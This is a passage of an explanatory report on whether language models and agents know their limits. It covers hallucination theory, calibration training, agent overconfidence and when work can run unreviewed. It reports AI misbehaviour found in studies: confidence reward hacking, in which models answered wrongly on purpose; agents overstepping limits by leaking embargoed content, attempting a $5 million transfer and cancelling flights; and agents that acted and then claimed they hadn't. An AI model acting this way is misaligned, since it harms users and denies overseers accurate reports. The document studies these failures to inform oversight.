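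This measure is strict, because a model can use its own uncertainty sensibly and still score badly if that uncertainty is a poor guide to its errors. For models whose token probabilities were available, Ackerman also compared the choices with how undecided the model had been between the options in the first test. The best model scored nearly 0.5 on that measure. The token probabilities separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC between 0.5 and 0.75, so even a model that used them perfectly would have missed many errors.

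In practice, the models gained little. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet lifted its team above what the better of the two partners would have scored alone, by 5.4 percentage points on GPQA and 8.6 on SimpleQA. Ackerman found several habits that held the models back:

- They relied on misleading cues. Several passed on questions with numerical answers more often, although they were better than average at those.
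- Some hardly ever passed on a question, even to a teammate who had got everything right. OpenAI's models had this bias almost without exception, and it may account for GPT-5's weak result.
- They were inconsistent. On the questions they kept, they gave a different answer from the one in the first test nearly 30% of the time.

An interim report on the same research, *Do frontier LLMs know what they know or know what they're going to say?*, shows that results depend heavily on a model's willingness to answer. Eight of eleven models scored better in the game than they had on the full set of GPQA questions, but only two did so on SimpleQA. The report traces some of the failures to models that passed on too many questions, such as Grok 3, and others to models that kept too many, such as GPT-4o. The gap between the two sets of questions looked much smaller on a measure of how well each model's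 choices tracked its knowledge. The report describes GPT-4.1 as "either confidently wrong or uncertainly right", which would be a very bad profile for an unsupervised system.

In another experiment, the Second Chance Game, Ackerman told a model that its earlier answer to a question was wrong and asked for a different one, without showing it the earlier answer. The model had to work out what it would have said and avoid it. As a control, he told it that the earlier answer had been lost in transmission. Many models changed their answers more often when told they were wrong than in the control, but even the best made only about half the changes they should have. For most of them, Ackerman couldn't rule out a cruder strategy, such as adding randomness to the choice. Only GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini passed all his checks on both sets of multiple-choice questions.

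The newest model in these experiments dates from August 2025, and the upward trend suggests that current models would do better. But the starting point was so low that they could improve a lot and still be far from reliable.

### Why language models guess

In a September 2025 paper, Adam Kalai and colleagues at OpenAI and Georgia Tech argue that pretraining leads models to hallucinate even if the training text contains no false statements, and that post-training then fails to correct this because most tests reward guessing.

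#### Errors from pretraining

The argument about pretraining starts with an easier task. Imagine a long list of statements, half of them valid and half of them random errors, and a judge who has to sort them. Any language model can act as the judge: count a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above a certain threshold, and otherwise count it as an error. A model that rarely produces errors must give high probabilities to valid statements and low ones to errors, so it must also be a good judge. Conversely, if the judge can't tell valid statements from errors, the model will produce errors. Kalai and colleagues prove a version of this:

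error rate of the model ≥ 2 × error rate of the judge − (valid responses ÷ wrong responses) − δ

Birthdays are a good example because they follow no pattern. If a person's birthday isn't in the training text, 3 July looks as plausible as any other date, and the judge can only guess. Its error rate is then close to 50%. The formula doubles that to nearly 100%, so almost every answer the model gives about such people will be wrong. The fraction in the formula makes little difference, because a question about a birthday has two valid responses (the correct date and "I don't know") and 364 wrong ones.

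The last term, δ, measures a kind of miscalibration. It is the difference between the total probability the model gives to all statements above the threshold and how often those statements occur in the training text. Pretraining pushes this difference towards zero, since any gap means the model could predict the text better by scaling those probabilities up or down.

In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2024), Kalai and Santosh Vempala estimated how common facts like the missing birthdays are, using a method that goes back to Alan Turing. Suppose a collector catches 100 butterflies, and 20 of them are the only one of their species in her net. The chance that her next butterfly belongs to a species she hasn't caught yet is then about 20%. Similarly, if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, about 20% of similar questions will concern birthdays that don't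 appear at all. A base model imitates writers who mostly state birthdays and seldom admit that they don't know them, so it answers these questions with a date, which is almost always wrong. It should therefore hallucinate on at least about 20% of birthday questions.

The 2025 paper extends this result to prompts and to "I don't know" responses. Its guaranteed minimum is lower than the round figure of 20%, because the formula subtracts a correction that shrinks as the training data grow. The correction is about 12 percentage points with a million training examples, which lowers the minimum to under 8%, and about 1.5 points with a hundred million.

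Some errors don't come from rare facts. DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3" when asked how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, even though the question contained the word. Models read tokens instead of letters, which makes spelling hard. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before it answers, spelled the word out and counted correctly. Models also repeat falsehoods that are common in their training text.

#### Grading that rewards guesses

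Post-training could in principle teach a model to say "I don't know" in all these cases. Kalai and colleagues think it often teaches models to guess instead, because developers optimise for tests that mark answers only as right or wrong. On such a test, a guess with a 1-in-365 chance of being right scores 1/365 of a point on average and "I don't know" scores nothing, so guessing is always the better strategy. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave only partial credit.

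They propose adding a SimpleQA-style penalty for wrong answers to ordinary tests, set at t/(1 − t) points, and stating the confidence threshold t in the instructions for each question. If a model has a probability p of being right, its expected score for answering is:

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

The expected score for answering is above zero when p(1 − t) is greater than (1 − p)t. Expanding both sides and cancelling −pt leaves p > t, so answering has a positive expected score only when the model's chance of being right, p, exceeds the threshold, t.

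| Threshold t | Penalty for a wrong answer | Expected score if the model answers with an 80% chance of being right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.6 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −1 |

The paper lists a penalty of 2 for a threshold of 75%, but its formula gives 3. AA-Omniscience's one-point penalty corresponds to a threshold of 50%, which is low for most work that nobody checks. For example, few people would want an agent to pay an invoice if it was only 51% sure of the account number.

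The instructions have to state the threshold because the right amount of caution depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. If testers don't disclose the penalty, their choice of penalty can determine whether a cautious model or a bold one scores higher. A good model can adjust to a stated penalty, so testers can vary the threshold and check whether the model adjusts correctly, without asking it to give its confidence as a percentage.

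OpenAI illustrates the problem with its SimpleQA comparison of o4-mini and gpt-5-thinking-mini. By accuracy alone, o4-mini ranks slightly ahead, although it gave nearly three times as many wrong answers. At a threshold of 90%, o4-mini would average −6.5 points per question and gpt-5-thinking-mini −2.1, so both would have scored higher by abstaining on every question. These scores are a little unfair, since the test's instructions didn't mention such a penalty.

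The comparison also suggests that gpt-5-thinking-mini has some ability to distinguish questions it can answer from those it can't. It attempted 48% of the questions and got 46% of those right, while o4-mini attempted 99% and got 24% of those right. If gpt-5-thinking-mini had abstained at random on half the questions, it would probably have lost about half its right answers, but its score across all questions was only two points lower than o4-mini's. The two models may differ in which questions they can answer, so this is weaker evidence than a test of a single model with and without permission to abstain. More than half of the answers gpt-5-thinking-mini attempted were still wrong.

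The explanation is plausible, but the paper doesn't test it by changing how a model is graded and measuring the effect. In a talk presenting the OpenAI work, Vempala called it "entirely theoretical". Experiments on training with different rewards provide some of the missing evidence.

### Whether hallucination is inevitable

The theorem in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* is narrower than the title suggests. It applies to base models that are calibrated in a special sense, meaning that their probabilities match the training text, including how often people state a fact and how often they admit ignorance. A chatbot could abstain on every birthday it didn't know and be perfectly calibrated in the ordinary sense on everything it did answer. The theorem wouldn't apply to that chatbot because its probabilities would no longer match the training text.

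Kalai and colleagues give a simple proof that a system can avoid hallucination altogether. Their example answers questions from a database, does arithmetic with a calculator, and says "I don't know" to everything else, though hardly anyone would pay for such a system. They also cite theoretical work showing that a model that goes beyond its training data must either produce some invalid output or miss some of the full range of valid output.

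OpenAI rejects the claim that hallucinations are inevitable, but accepts that no model will ever answer every question correctly, because some questions are unanswerable. It also says that small models may be able to recognise their limits more easily. A model with no knowledge of Māori can decline every question in Māori, whereas one with a little has to assess each question separately.

The difficult part is abstaining only on the questions the model would get wrong. That requires discrimination, which was weak in Ackerman's experiments.

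### Training a model to state its confidence

Developers usually train reasoning models with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, which has the same flaw as an ordinary quiz. Damani and colleagues, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had the model state a confidence q along with each answer and subtracted the Brier penalty from the reward:

reward = a − (q − a)²

A right answer at 100% confidence earns a reward of 1. A wrong answer earns −1 at 100% confidence and 0 at 0% confidence. If the model has a probability p of being right, it maximizes its expected reward by stating p as its confidence. That expected reward is p − p(1 − p) = p², which grows with p, so the model also does best to give the answer most likely to be right.

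This second property is easy to lose. With the Brier penalty alone, an honest model's expected reward is −p(1 − p), which is −0.24 on a question where its best answer has a 40% chance of being right. The model could get 0, the maximum, by giving an answer that is certainly false and stating 0% confidence. *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) calls this confidence reward hacking and shows that the combined reward is safe as long as the Brier penalty has no more weight than correctness. If a developer doubles the penalty, a deliberately false answer has a higher expected reward whenever the model's best answer has less than a 50% chance of being right. In the paper's experiments, models trained with unsafe rewards sometimes learned to answer wrongly on purpose.

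Tan and colleagues also connect this method with the threshold quiz. Suppose a tester asks the same question at every threshold from 0 to 1, and the model answers whenever its stated confidence is above the threshold. They prove that a weighted sum of the scores is a safe reward, whatever weight the tester gives each threshold. With suitable weights, the sum is exactly the reward that Damani and colleagues used. Other weights push a model towards overconfidence or underconfidence, so a developer could choose weights that make a system with access to the payroll more cautious.

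Damani and colleagues used their reward to train Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model with about seven billion parameters, on 20,000 questions that each came with eight paragraphs of text. A full answer needed two particular paragraphs, and the researchers had removed one or both in two-thirds of cases, so the model had to notice when something was missing. They then tested the model on six unfamiliar sets of questions about trivia, science, mathematics and common sense.

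| | Right (training task) | ECE | AUROC | Right (new tasks) | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Reward for right answers only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Reward for right answers and calibration | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

The ordinary reward made the model better at the training task but left its stated confidence useless. Its figures are what one would expect if it stated 100% confidence in every answer. On the new tasks, its calibration was worse than before training, which supports the claim that right-or-wrong grading produces overconfidence. The combined reward nearly eliminated the calibration error on the training task and lowered accuracy by about one percentage point.

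More reliable confidence estimates can make a model more capable, as well as more honest about its limits. When Damani and colleagues let the model attempt a question several times and gave more weight to its confident attempts, it got more questions right.

*From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty* (2026) replaces the Brier reward with one based on entropy, a measure of how spread out a set of probabilities is. *RL-ARC* (October 2026) also rewards the confidence that a model expresses during its reasoning, and is designed to improve calibration "without substantially sacrificing accuracy".

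Training for calibration can lower accuracy by much more than one point. In a second experiment, on mathematics, Damani and colleagues first trained some models on 500 examples of how to analyse uncertainty, written by DeepSeek-R1. These models were the best calibrated, but their accuracy on other kinds of questions dropped significantly. The researchers suspect that the examples made the models lose some of what they had learned earlier.

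Abstaining also withholds correct answers, even when a model is perfectly calibrated. A model with a 90% confidence threshold declines every question on which it has an 80% chance of being right. For every hundred such questions, its user avoids 20 wrong answers but loses 80 right ones. That trade-off may be sensible for drug doses, but it would be very frustrating in a search engine.

It is also unclear how well calibration carries over to new kinds of tasks. In the experiment with the missing paragraphs, the ECE rose from 0.03 on the training task to 0.21 on the new ones, and Kadavath and colleagues had found the same problem in 2022. The AUROC barely changed, from 0.69 to 0.68, so the model was still about as good at ranking its answers by how likely they were to be right, but its percentages were no longer accurate. A company could correct the percentages after collecting enough marked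 examples of the new task. Until then, somebody would have to check the work to find out whether answers given 90% confidence were right 90% of the time or only 70%.

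## Do AI agents know when they will fail and when not to act?

A model can judge its answer to a quiz question after writing it, but an agent deciding whether to take on a job has to predict what it will do over perhaps dozens of steps, using files it hasn't opened and tools that may not work. An agent asked to move customer records to a new database, for example, can't yet know that half the phone numbers are in the wrong column. It learns more as it works, but by the time it realises the move has gone wrong, it may already have done something it can't undo, such as deleting the old database.

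Small errors in confidence also grow over a long job. Suppose a job has 20 independent steps, each with a 90% chance of success, and every step must succeed. The agent will complete the job 12% of the time (0.9²⁰). If it estimates a 95% chance for each step, it will estimate a 36% chance for the whole job, about three times the true figure.

The steps of a real job aren't independent. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, ran agents in ALFWorld, a simulated household where a planning program could check whether each step took the agent further from its goal. For one agent, multiplying the success rates of the first 20 steps gave an estimate that 49% of runs would complete them without a wrong step. The actual figure was 62%, because wrong steps tended to cluster in the same runs. An agent could therefore judge each step well and still give a poor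 forecast for the whole job, so researchers have to test those forecasts directly.

### Forecasts before the work starts

Barkan and colleagues asked models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families how likely they were to solve each of 1,140 Python programming tasks from the BigCodeBench benchmark, and separately had them attempt the tasks. Every model predicted more successes than it achieved. Most could still tell likely successes from likely failures better than chance, as measured by AUROC, but newer and larger models were usually no better at this. The Claude models were the exception. As their general ability rose, their overconfidence fell steadily and their AUROC seemed to improve, although most of them still had a lower AUROC than several Llama and GPT models.

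A second experiment attached rewards and penalties to the models' forecasts. It offered each model a series of work contracts to solve BigCodeBench tasks. If the model accepted a contract, it earned $1 for solving the task and lost $1 for failing. To maximize its earnings, a model should accept when its chance of success is above 50%. The experiment used 512 series of nine contracts, with tasks chosen so that the model had a 50% chance of being able to solve each one. After each contract it accepted, the model learned whether it had succeeded and how much it had earned so far. Accepting every contract would earn nothing on average, the same as declining them all.

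Claude 3.5 Sonnet at first accepted far too many contracts, but by the fifth contract it was accepting about half, the right share, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour and roughly broke even. The other Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also learned to earn much more. But every model's average forecast of success stayed above 50%, even though the models kept failing about half the tasks they attempted.

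The models that earned more had become choosier in general, but not much better at telling which tasks they could do. For example, if each success earned $1 and each failure lost $1, a model that could complete 50 of 100 contracts would break even by accepting them all. If it accepted only the 50 it was most confident about and completed 32, it would earn $14. If it could tell perfectly which contracts it could complete, it would earn $50. If it couldn't tell at all, it would gain nothing from being choosier, because half the contracts it accepted would still fail.

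The models made roughly rational decisions given the probabilities they stated, with some aversion to risk. Their decisions were poor because those probabilities were too high. This suggests that an agent with better estimates would also behave differently, without separate training in decision-making.

Barkan and colleagues had to switch off hidden reasoning in both experiments, because a model could otherwise have solved the whole task before giving its "forecast". The results may therefore understate what reasoning models can do. The models are also old; the newest, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, date from autumn 2025. The researchers did not compare the models with people, but they cite work on trivia questions and hand-drawn pictures in which models discriminated about as well as people did, or better.

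*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested slightly newer models on harder work. It used 100 randomly chosen tasks from SWE-bench Pro, which typically require changing about a hundred lines of code across four files. One copy of a model did the work, and separate copies estimated its chance of success. Before the work began, a copy could explore the existing code but not change or run it. During the work, copies read the record so far. Afterwards, copies reviewed the finished patch (the proposed code change).

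The table gives the average forecast at each stage, with the AUROC in brackets.

| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks actually solved | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Before the work | 70% (0.62) | 99% (0.53) | 64% (0.64) |
| A quarter of the way through | 67% (0.53) | 87% (0.49) | 58% (0.62) |
| Three-quarters of the way through | 47% (0.53) | 67% (0.64) | 17% (0.52) |
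| Ordinary review of the patch | 73% (0.58) | 77% (0.51) | 61% (0.55) |
| Review that hunts for bugs | 61% (0.55) | 62% (0.57) | 47% (0.64) |

Before starting, Gemini 3 Pro predicted that it would succeed at almost every task, but it solved about a fifth of them. Comparing several models' predictions wouldn't have helped much, because all three models made the same prediction, success or failure, for 87% of the tasks. Only 13% of those shared predictions were correct.

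The AUROCs are imprecise because there were only 100 tasks. The true value for GPT-5.2-Codex, measured at 0.62, could plausibly be anywhere from 0.50 to 0.75. But the forecasts made before the work were 35 to 77 percentage points too high, which is too much to be due to chance.

### Forecasts during the work

Barkan and colleagues expected agents to get better at predicting whether they would succeed at a task as they learned more about it. They gave ten models 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, with up to 70 tool calls per task. After each call, the model estimated its chance of eventually succeeding.

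All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Only GPT-4o, the weakest model in the experiment, became much less overconfident. Four of the ten models, all from OpenAI, were clearly better at telling their successes from their failures after submitting their answer than at the first step. The reasoning models did no better than the others, even though they could use their hidden reasoning in this experiment.

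The Sonnet models show that an agent can gain information and still end up with a worse forecast of its own success. Early in the work, their confidence rose faster on tasks they would solve than on tasks they would fail, which improved their discrimination, or ability to tell the two apart. But their confidence on the tasks they would fail kept rising, until their discrimination was worse than at the start. Several of the models recovered much of the loss when the researchers asked them to review the answer they had submitted.

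In the experiment by Kaddour and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.5's average forecast of success instead fell from 58% to 17%, well below its true success rate. One possible reason is that Barkan and colleagues asked the agent doing the work, whereas Kaddour and colleagues asked a separate copy to look for signs of confusion. The copy may have given a low forecast simply because the work was unfinished.

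These drops in confidence were a poor guide to the outcome. Opus 4.5's forecasts fell by 46 points on the tasks it later solved and by 38 points on those it failed. A company that stopped the agent whenever its confidence fell sharply would have interrupted successful attempts at least as readily as failing ones.

Lin and colleagues also tracked forecasts step by step. Two models answered 300 HotpotQA questions, which require facts from more than one Wikipedia article, taking at most six steps per question. Two small models did chores in ALFWorld in up to 50 steps. The table shows by how many percentage points the average forecast exceeded the actual success rate. A negative number means the model was underconfident.

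| | Early in the run | Late in the run |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, HotpotQA | −9.6 | 28.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, HotpotQA | 24.5 | 60.8 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, ALFWorld | −11.7 | 42.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ALFWorld | 30.1 | 83.2 |

The late figure for Gemini 3.1 Pro rests on only 13 forecasts, but the direction is the same in all four rows. This is partly because successful runs tend to finish early, so an agent still working near the step limit will probably fail. In ALFWorld, the agents largely failed to use this clue. A formula based only on the number of steps taken reached an AUROC of about 0.76 for both Qwen3.5-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, while the models' own forecasts reached 0.53 and 0.29 respectively. Llama's score is worse than chance, which means it tended to be more confident in runs that failed than in runs that succeeded. On HotpotQA, where most runs were short, the step count was useless for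 predicting Gemini 3.1 Pro's results, and the model's own forecasts were a better guide.

Overconfidence late in a run also makes an agent's forecasts harder to correct from outside. When Lin and colleagues fitted a single correction to the forecasts of Qwen2.5-32B, the calibration error fell from 0.125 to 0.028, but the correction mostly removed errors from early in the run and left the late overconfidence almost unchanged. A company would need to adjust for how far the job had progressed, which requires enough records of long jobs.

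A warning late in a run may not help much. In ALFWorld runs with a wrong step, the first such step came about 35% of the way through for Qwen3.5-9B and 20% for Llama-3.1-8B. Both models were about 85% confident in that step. In roughly six of ten such runs, the agent later got back to where it had been before the mistake, but only 10% of these runs succeeded for Qwen and 8% for Llama. The researchers attribute this to the steps the agents used up undoing the mistake.

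### Reviewing the finished work

In Kaddour and colleagues' results, the ordinary reviewers of finished patches were slightly worse at telling successes from failures than the copies that made forecasts before the work began, even though a finished patch should be easier to judge than a plan. This was true of all three models, but the differences are small enough to be due to chance.

The researchers suspect that a plausible patch reassures the reviewer. In one task, the agent had to add a dark-mode setting to a web browser. The copy that made the early forecast gave the agent a 45% chance of success, predicting that it would have trouble finding the exact name of the setting. The reviewer, shown code that looked sensible, put the chance at 82%, but the patch failed.

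Telling the reviewer to look for bugs reduced overconfidence by 13 to 15 percentage points, at about twice the cost per patch. In one case, a patch that added one line to the software behind Open Library, an online book catalogue, failed. An ordinary reviewer had given it an 85% chance of working. The reviewer told to look for bugs gave it 25%, because it found that another part of the program would leave out the new information.

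For GPT-5.2-Codex, the instruction to look for bugs lowered confidence about equally on good and bad patches, so a simple statistical correction would have worked better. For the other two models, confidence fell more on the bad patches, as it should, though the sample is too small to be sure. The reviewers were still seriously overconfident. Ordinary reviewers gave 72% of the failed patches a confidence rating of 70% or more, and bug-hunting reviewers rated 45% of them that high. If a company accepted every patch with such a rating, nearly half of the bad ones would get through even with bug-hunting reviewers.

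All three research groups found that agents usually expect to succeed more often than they do, and that their confidence only weakly predicts which jobs will fail. The researchers disagree about whether confidence rises or falls during a job, which seems to depend on the model, the task and how they ask. The coding experiments defined success as passing automated tests. Those tests can reject a patch that works, making an agent that correctly predicted success look overconfident, but this is unlikely to explain gaps as wide as those in the table.

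### Recognising when not to act

An agent may be able to do something it shouldn't do. Sending a large payment to the wrong account takes no more skill than sending it to the right one, so an accurate forecast of success wouldn't stop the agent.

*AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents hold back when they should, using 263 pairs of tasks in 42 simulated software environments. Each pair consists of a sound task, which the agent should carry out, and a flawed one that differs in a single detail, where the agent should refuse or ask for clarification. In one flawed task, the agent has to write a briefing from the approved 2024 version of a legal document, but the official registry lists the approved version as being from 2025.

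The benchmark covers eight kinds of situation. An agent can spot the first five in the table from its instructions and list of tools, but discovers the other three only while working. The examples here are invented, and the scores are averages over the 17 models in the study.

| Situation | Example | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Missing information | "Book a table for Friday", with no restaurant named | 51% |
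| Ambiguous request | "Clean up the shared folder" | 39% |
| Conflicting instructions | "Email all staff, but don't contact the sales team" | 33% |
| High stakes | "Wipe the backup drives", with no sign that anyone approved it | 36% |
| Insufficient tools | A request to phone a supplier, when the agent can only send emails | 67% |
| Tool failure | The program that verifies account numbers stops working | 56% |
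| Conflicting evidence | Two records give different addresses for a customer | 28% |
| Emerging risk | A file that the agent is about to publish turns out to contain passwords | 55% |

The score is paired accuracy, the share of pairs in which the agent handles both tasks correctly. An agent that always refuses gets every sound task wrong, so it scores 0, though it would get full marks on a test made up only of flawed tasks. An agent that always acts gets every flawed task wrong and also scores 0. An agent that acts at random with probability p gets both tasks right with probability p(1 − p), which is at most 25%. To do better than that, an agent has to notice the difference between the two tasks.

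The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 59.5%, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 at 59.4%. Thirteen of the 17 models scored below 50%. On average, models handled 81% of the sound tasks correctly but only 59% of the flawed ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro handled 91% of the sound tasks and 65% of the flawed ones correctly, while Opus 4.7 handled 77% and 79%. Opus 4.7 was the only model that was better at holding back on flawed tasks than at acting on sound ones.

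Agents often had the relevant information and went ahead anyway. When the problem emerged during the work, 74% of failures happened after a tool's output had shown it. GPT-5.4 repeated a label marking a document as confidential and embargoed, then produced the protected content. Three models tried to transfer $5 million and failed only because the simulated account didn't have enough money. Seven models cancelled a flight before they identified that the instructions for rebooking it were contradictory.

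The agents were no more cautious when their actions would change something. They correctly held back on 59% of the flawed tasks that involved an action such as sending an email or deleting a file, and on 62% of those that only required a report. A sensible human assistant would probably be much more careful about deleting a file than about writing a report.

Liu and colleagues also looked at how agents failed on the flawed tasks. In 18% of runs, the agent took no forbidden action but never reported the problem, which does no damage but leaves the user uninformed. In 20%, it went ahead without objecting. In 2.6%, it acted and then claimed that it hadn't. This last failure was rare but is the most dangerous, because the user has no reason to check.

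Liu and colleagues conclude that knowing when to abstain is largely independent of skill at solving tasks. Within each model, success on a sound task was almost unrelated to success on its flawed counterpart (the average correlation was −0.10). Newer Claude and Gemini models were better at abstaining than earlier ones, by 13 and 22 percentage points, while the GPT-5 and DeepSeek families became better at acting and worse at abstaining.

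The conclusion may be somewhat too strong. The score for sound tasks records whether the agent went ahead with the necessary actions, not how well it did the whole job. A model that is more inclined to act will do better on the sound tasks and worse on the flawed ones, whatever its skill. A comparison with a separate measure of ability would be more convincing. Still, the results for GPT-5 and DeepSeek are good evidence that developers can make an agent better at finishing tasks without making it better at declining flawed ones.

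An automated system wrote the tasks, and each model attempted each one only once. Three people independently checked a sample of 100 pairs and judged 94% to 98% of them well designed, so faulty tasks probably explain only a small part of the low scores.

### Training agents to hold back

Developers may be able to train some of this overconfidence away. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) trained the small model Qwen2.5-7B to state at every step how likely its current attempt was to succeed. The model made several attempts at each task, and the training reward compared its confidence at each step with how that attempt ended. In ALFWorld, the calibration error fell from 0.42 to below 0.12, and the agent solved as many tasks as before. Its ability to distinguish attempts that would succeed from those that would fail improved less, with the AUROC for the first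 few steps rising by between 0.05 and 0.10, depending on the reward used.

An agent can get a good AUROC just by identifying which tasks are hard. Hathidara compared successful and failed attempts at the same task to test whether the model could also detect when an attempt was going badly. The trained agent could predict from its first step which tasks it would fail, but it was much worse at telling a good attempt from a bad one. A company could use predictions of which tasks are hard to decide what to give an agent, but they wouldn't help much if the agent then did a suitable task badly.

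Training on real requests can also teach a model to decline. In *EARS*, Xie, Lu and colleagues (2026) worked on Shopify's assistant for online shopkeepers, in which a coordinating model passes requests to smaller specialist models. They trained two specialists to hand back requests they couldn't fulfil and to give a reason, such as missing information or a request meant for a different specialist. The share of requests handled correctly, counting justified refusals as correct, rose from 68.5% to 78.9%. These specialists do narrow jobs with well-understood limits, so the method may be harder to apply to an agent that can do almost anything on a computer.

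### Evidence on newer models

Most of these experiments used models that developers have since replaced. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested several newer ones, mainly on how well they predict and control the time they take. When asked to work for a set period, GPT-6 Astra finished within 5% of that period in 63% of runs, and Claude Fable 5.1 in only 4%. Agents mostly overestimated how long a task would take them, whereas people tend to underestimate. These results can't show whether overconfidence about success has fallen, because an agent can predict its running time without knowing whether its work will be any good.

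## How much work could run without review?

An agent that sometimes fails can still do part of its work without review, as long as its failures are rare or cheap enough. A company can decide what to leave unreviewed by comparing expected costs. It should skip a review when

chance of an error × loss from an uncaught error < cost of the review

Suppose a company gives an agent 100 tasks and the agent gets 80 right. An uncaught error costs $20, and a review costs $2 and catches every error. Without review, the 20 errors cost $400. Reviewing every task costs $200 and is the better choice, because the expected loss on an unreviewed task is $4, twice the cost of a review.

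Now suppose the agent also marks the tasks it considers safe. It marks 60, and 59 of them are right. The company doesn't review those 60 and loses $20 on the one error. Reviewing the other 40 costs $80, for a total of $100. The agent's accuracy is unchanged at 80 tasks right, but 60% of its work now runs without review and the company pays half as much.

This works only if the marks are good. In the example, they have an AUROC of 0.84. If the agent marked 60 tasks at random, about 12 of the 20 errors would be among them, and the total cost would be $320. Marking costs less than the $200 needed to review everything only if fewer than six errors are among the 60 marked tasks, which takes an AUROC of about 0.69. The highest AUROC in Kaddour and colleagues' coding experiment was 0.64. An agent with that AUROC might still save the company money if it marked only the few tasks it was surest about.

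The best policy also depends on what an error costs. The table keeps everything else in the example the same.

| Cost of an uncaught error | Tasks to review without the marks | Tasks to review with the marks |
|---|---|---|
| Less than about $4 | 0 | 0 |
| About $4 to $10 | 0 | 40 |
| $10 to $120 | 100 | 40 |
| More than $120 | 100 | 100 |

Better self-knowledge can therefore lead to more review as well as less. When an error costs $8, a company would check nothing without the marks, but with them it would check the 40 doubtful tasks. When an error costs more than $120, it pays to check the other tasks too, even though only one in 60 is wrong.

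An average loss can be misleading, because most agent failures are harmless but some are catastrophic, as *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) points out. An average of $20 could come from 19 errors that cost $1 each and one that costs $381. The company would do better to estimate the loss for each kind of task. It might, for example, review all payments, even those the agent marks as safe.

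The estimated loss should also include harms other than ordinary mistakes. Suppose the AI does something worse in one task in 1,000, such as bypassing a security restriction, and a reviewer would have caught it. Leaving the 60 marked tasks unreviewed then saves money only if each such event costs less than about $1,700. A company that estimates its losses from a record of ordinary mistakes would leave out these harms and review too few tasks.

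### Long tasks

If an agent gets 99% of steps right and a job has 100 steps, it will complete the job without an error only 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰). If it notices and fixes nine in ten of its errors, only one step in 1,000 leaves a lasting error, and it completes the job 90% of the time (0.999¹⁰⁰). Making a tenth as many errors would have the same effect. The longest job it can complete half the time grows from 69 steps to 693.

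The calculation assumes that each step fails independently, but Lin and colleagues found that errors often cluster in the same runs. Suppose an agent makes no errors on half of its jobs and gets 2% of steps wrong on the other half. It gets 99% of steps right on average, but it completes 57% of the 100-step jobs instead of 37%.

Repairs can also come too late, as they usually did in Lin and colleagues' household simulation.

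### Time horizons

Researchers can rarely count the steps in a real job, so they often measure its length by how long a person would take. METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, did this with 170 tasks in software engineering, cybersecurity, machine learning and general reasoning. It estimated each model's 50% time horizon, the task length at which the model has a 50% chance of success. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in METR's tests in early 2025, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes. Its 80% horizon was only 15 minutes, because agents fail more often on longer tasks.

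Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple explanation for the gap. In his model, an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of human working time, just as a radioactive atom has the same chance of decaying in every minute. If it has a 50% chance of completing Monday's work, it has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. With h as the 50% horizon, the chance of completing a task of length t is:

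success rate = 0.5^(t/h)

The 80% horizon should then be about a third of the 50% horizon, the 90% horizon a seventh and the 99% horizon a seventieth. METR's figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet put the 80% horizon at a quarter of the 50% horizon, a difference Ord considers within the margin of error. METR estimated at the time that horizons doubled every seven months. At that rate, agents would reach 99% reliability on tasks of a given length about four years after reaching 50%. Faster doubling would shorten this delay proportionally.

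*Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* offers an alternative that fits the data about as well. It treats a task's length as a difficulty rating, like a chess player's Elo rating, and doesn't assume a long chain of steps.

In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave up the constant failure rate. Gus Hamilton had fitted METR's data with a more flexible curve called a Weibull distribution:

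success rate = 0.5^((t/h)^k)

The half-life model is the case where k is 1. If k is below 1, the failure rate appears to fall as the task goes on. Hamilton estimated k at around 0.6 for AI models and 0.37 for people. If a person and an AI model had the same 50% horizon, the person would therefore do better on very long tasks and worse on very short ones.

The choice of curve makes a large difference to the horizon at high reliability. The table shows horizons for a hypothetical agent that completes ten-hour tasks half the time. The last row uses the type of curve that METR fits, with a slope that makes the 80% horizon a quarter of the 50% horizon.

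| Curve | 80% horizon | 90% horizon | 99% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant failure rate | 3 h 13 min | 1 h 31 min | 9 min |
| Weibull, k = 0.6 | 1 h 31 min | 26 min | 31 seconds |
| METR's type of curve | 2 h 30 min | 1 h 7 min | 6 min |

Ord reports that the Weibull curve gives a 99% horizon one-twentieth as long as the one from METR's type of curve, and that the data can't show which curve is right. He therefore calls 99% horizons "deeply uncertain". A company that needed 99% reliability couldn't tell from METR's data whether to trust this agent with several minutes of unreviewed work or half a minute.

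#### Does the failure rate really fall during a task?

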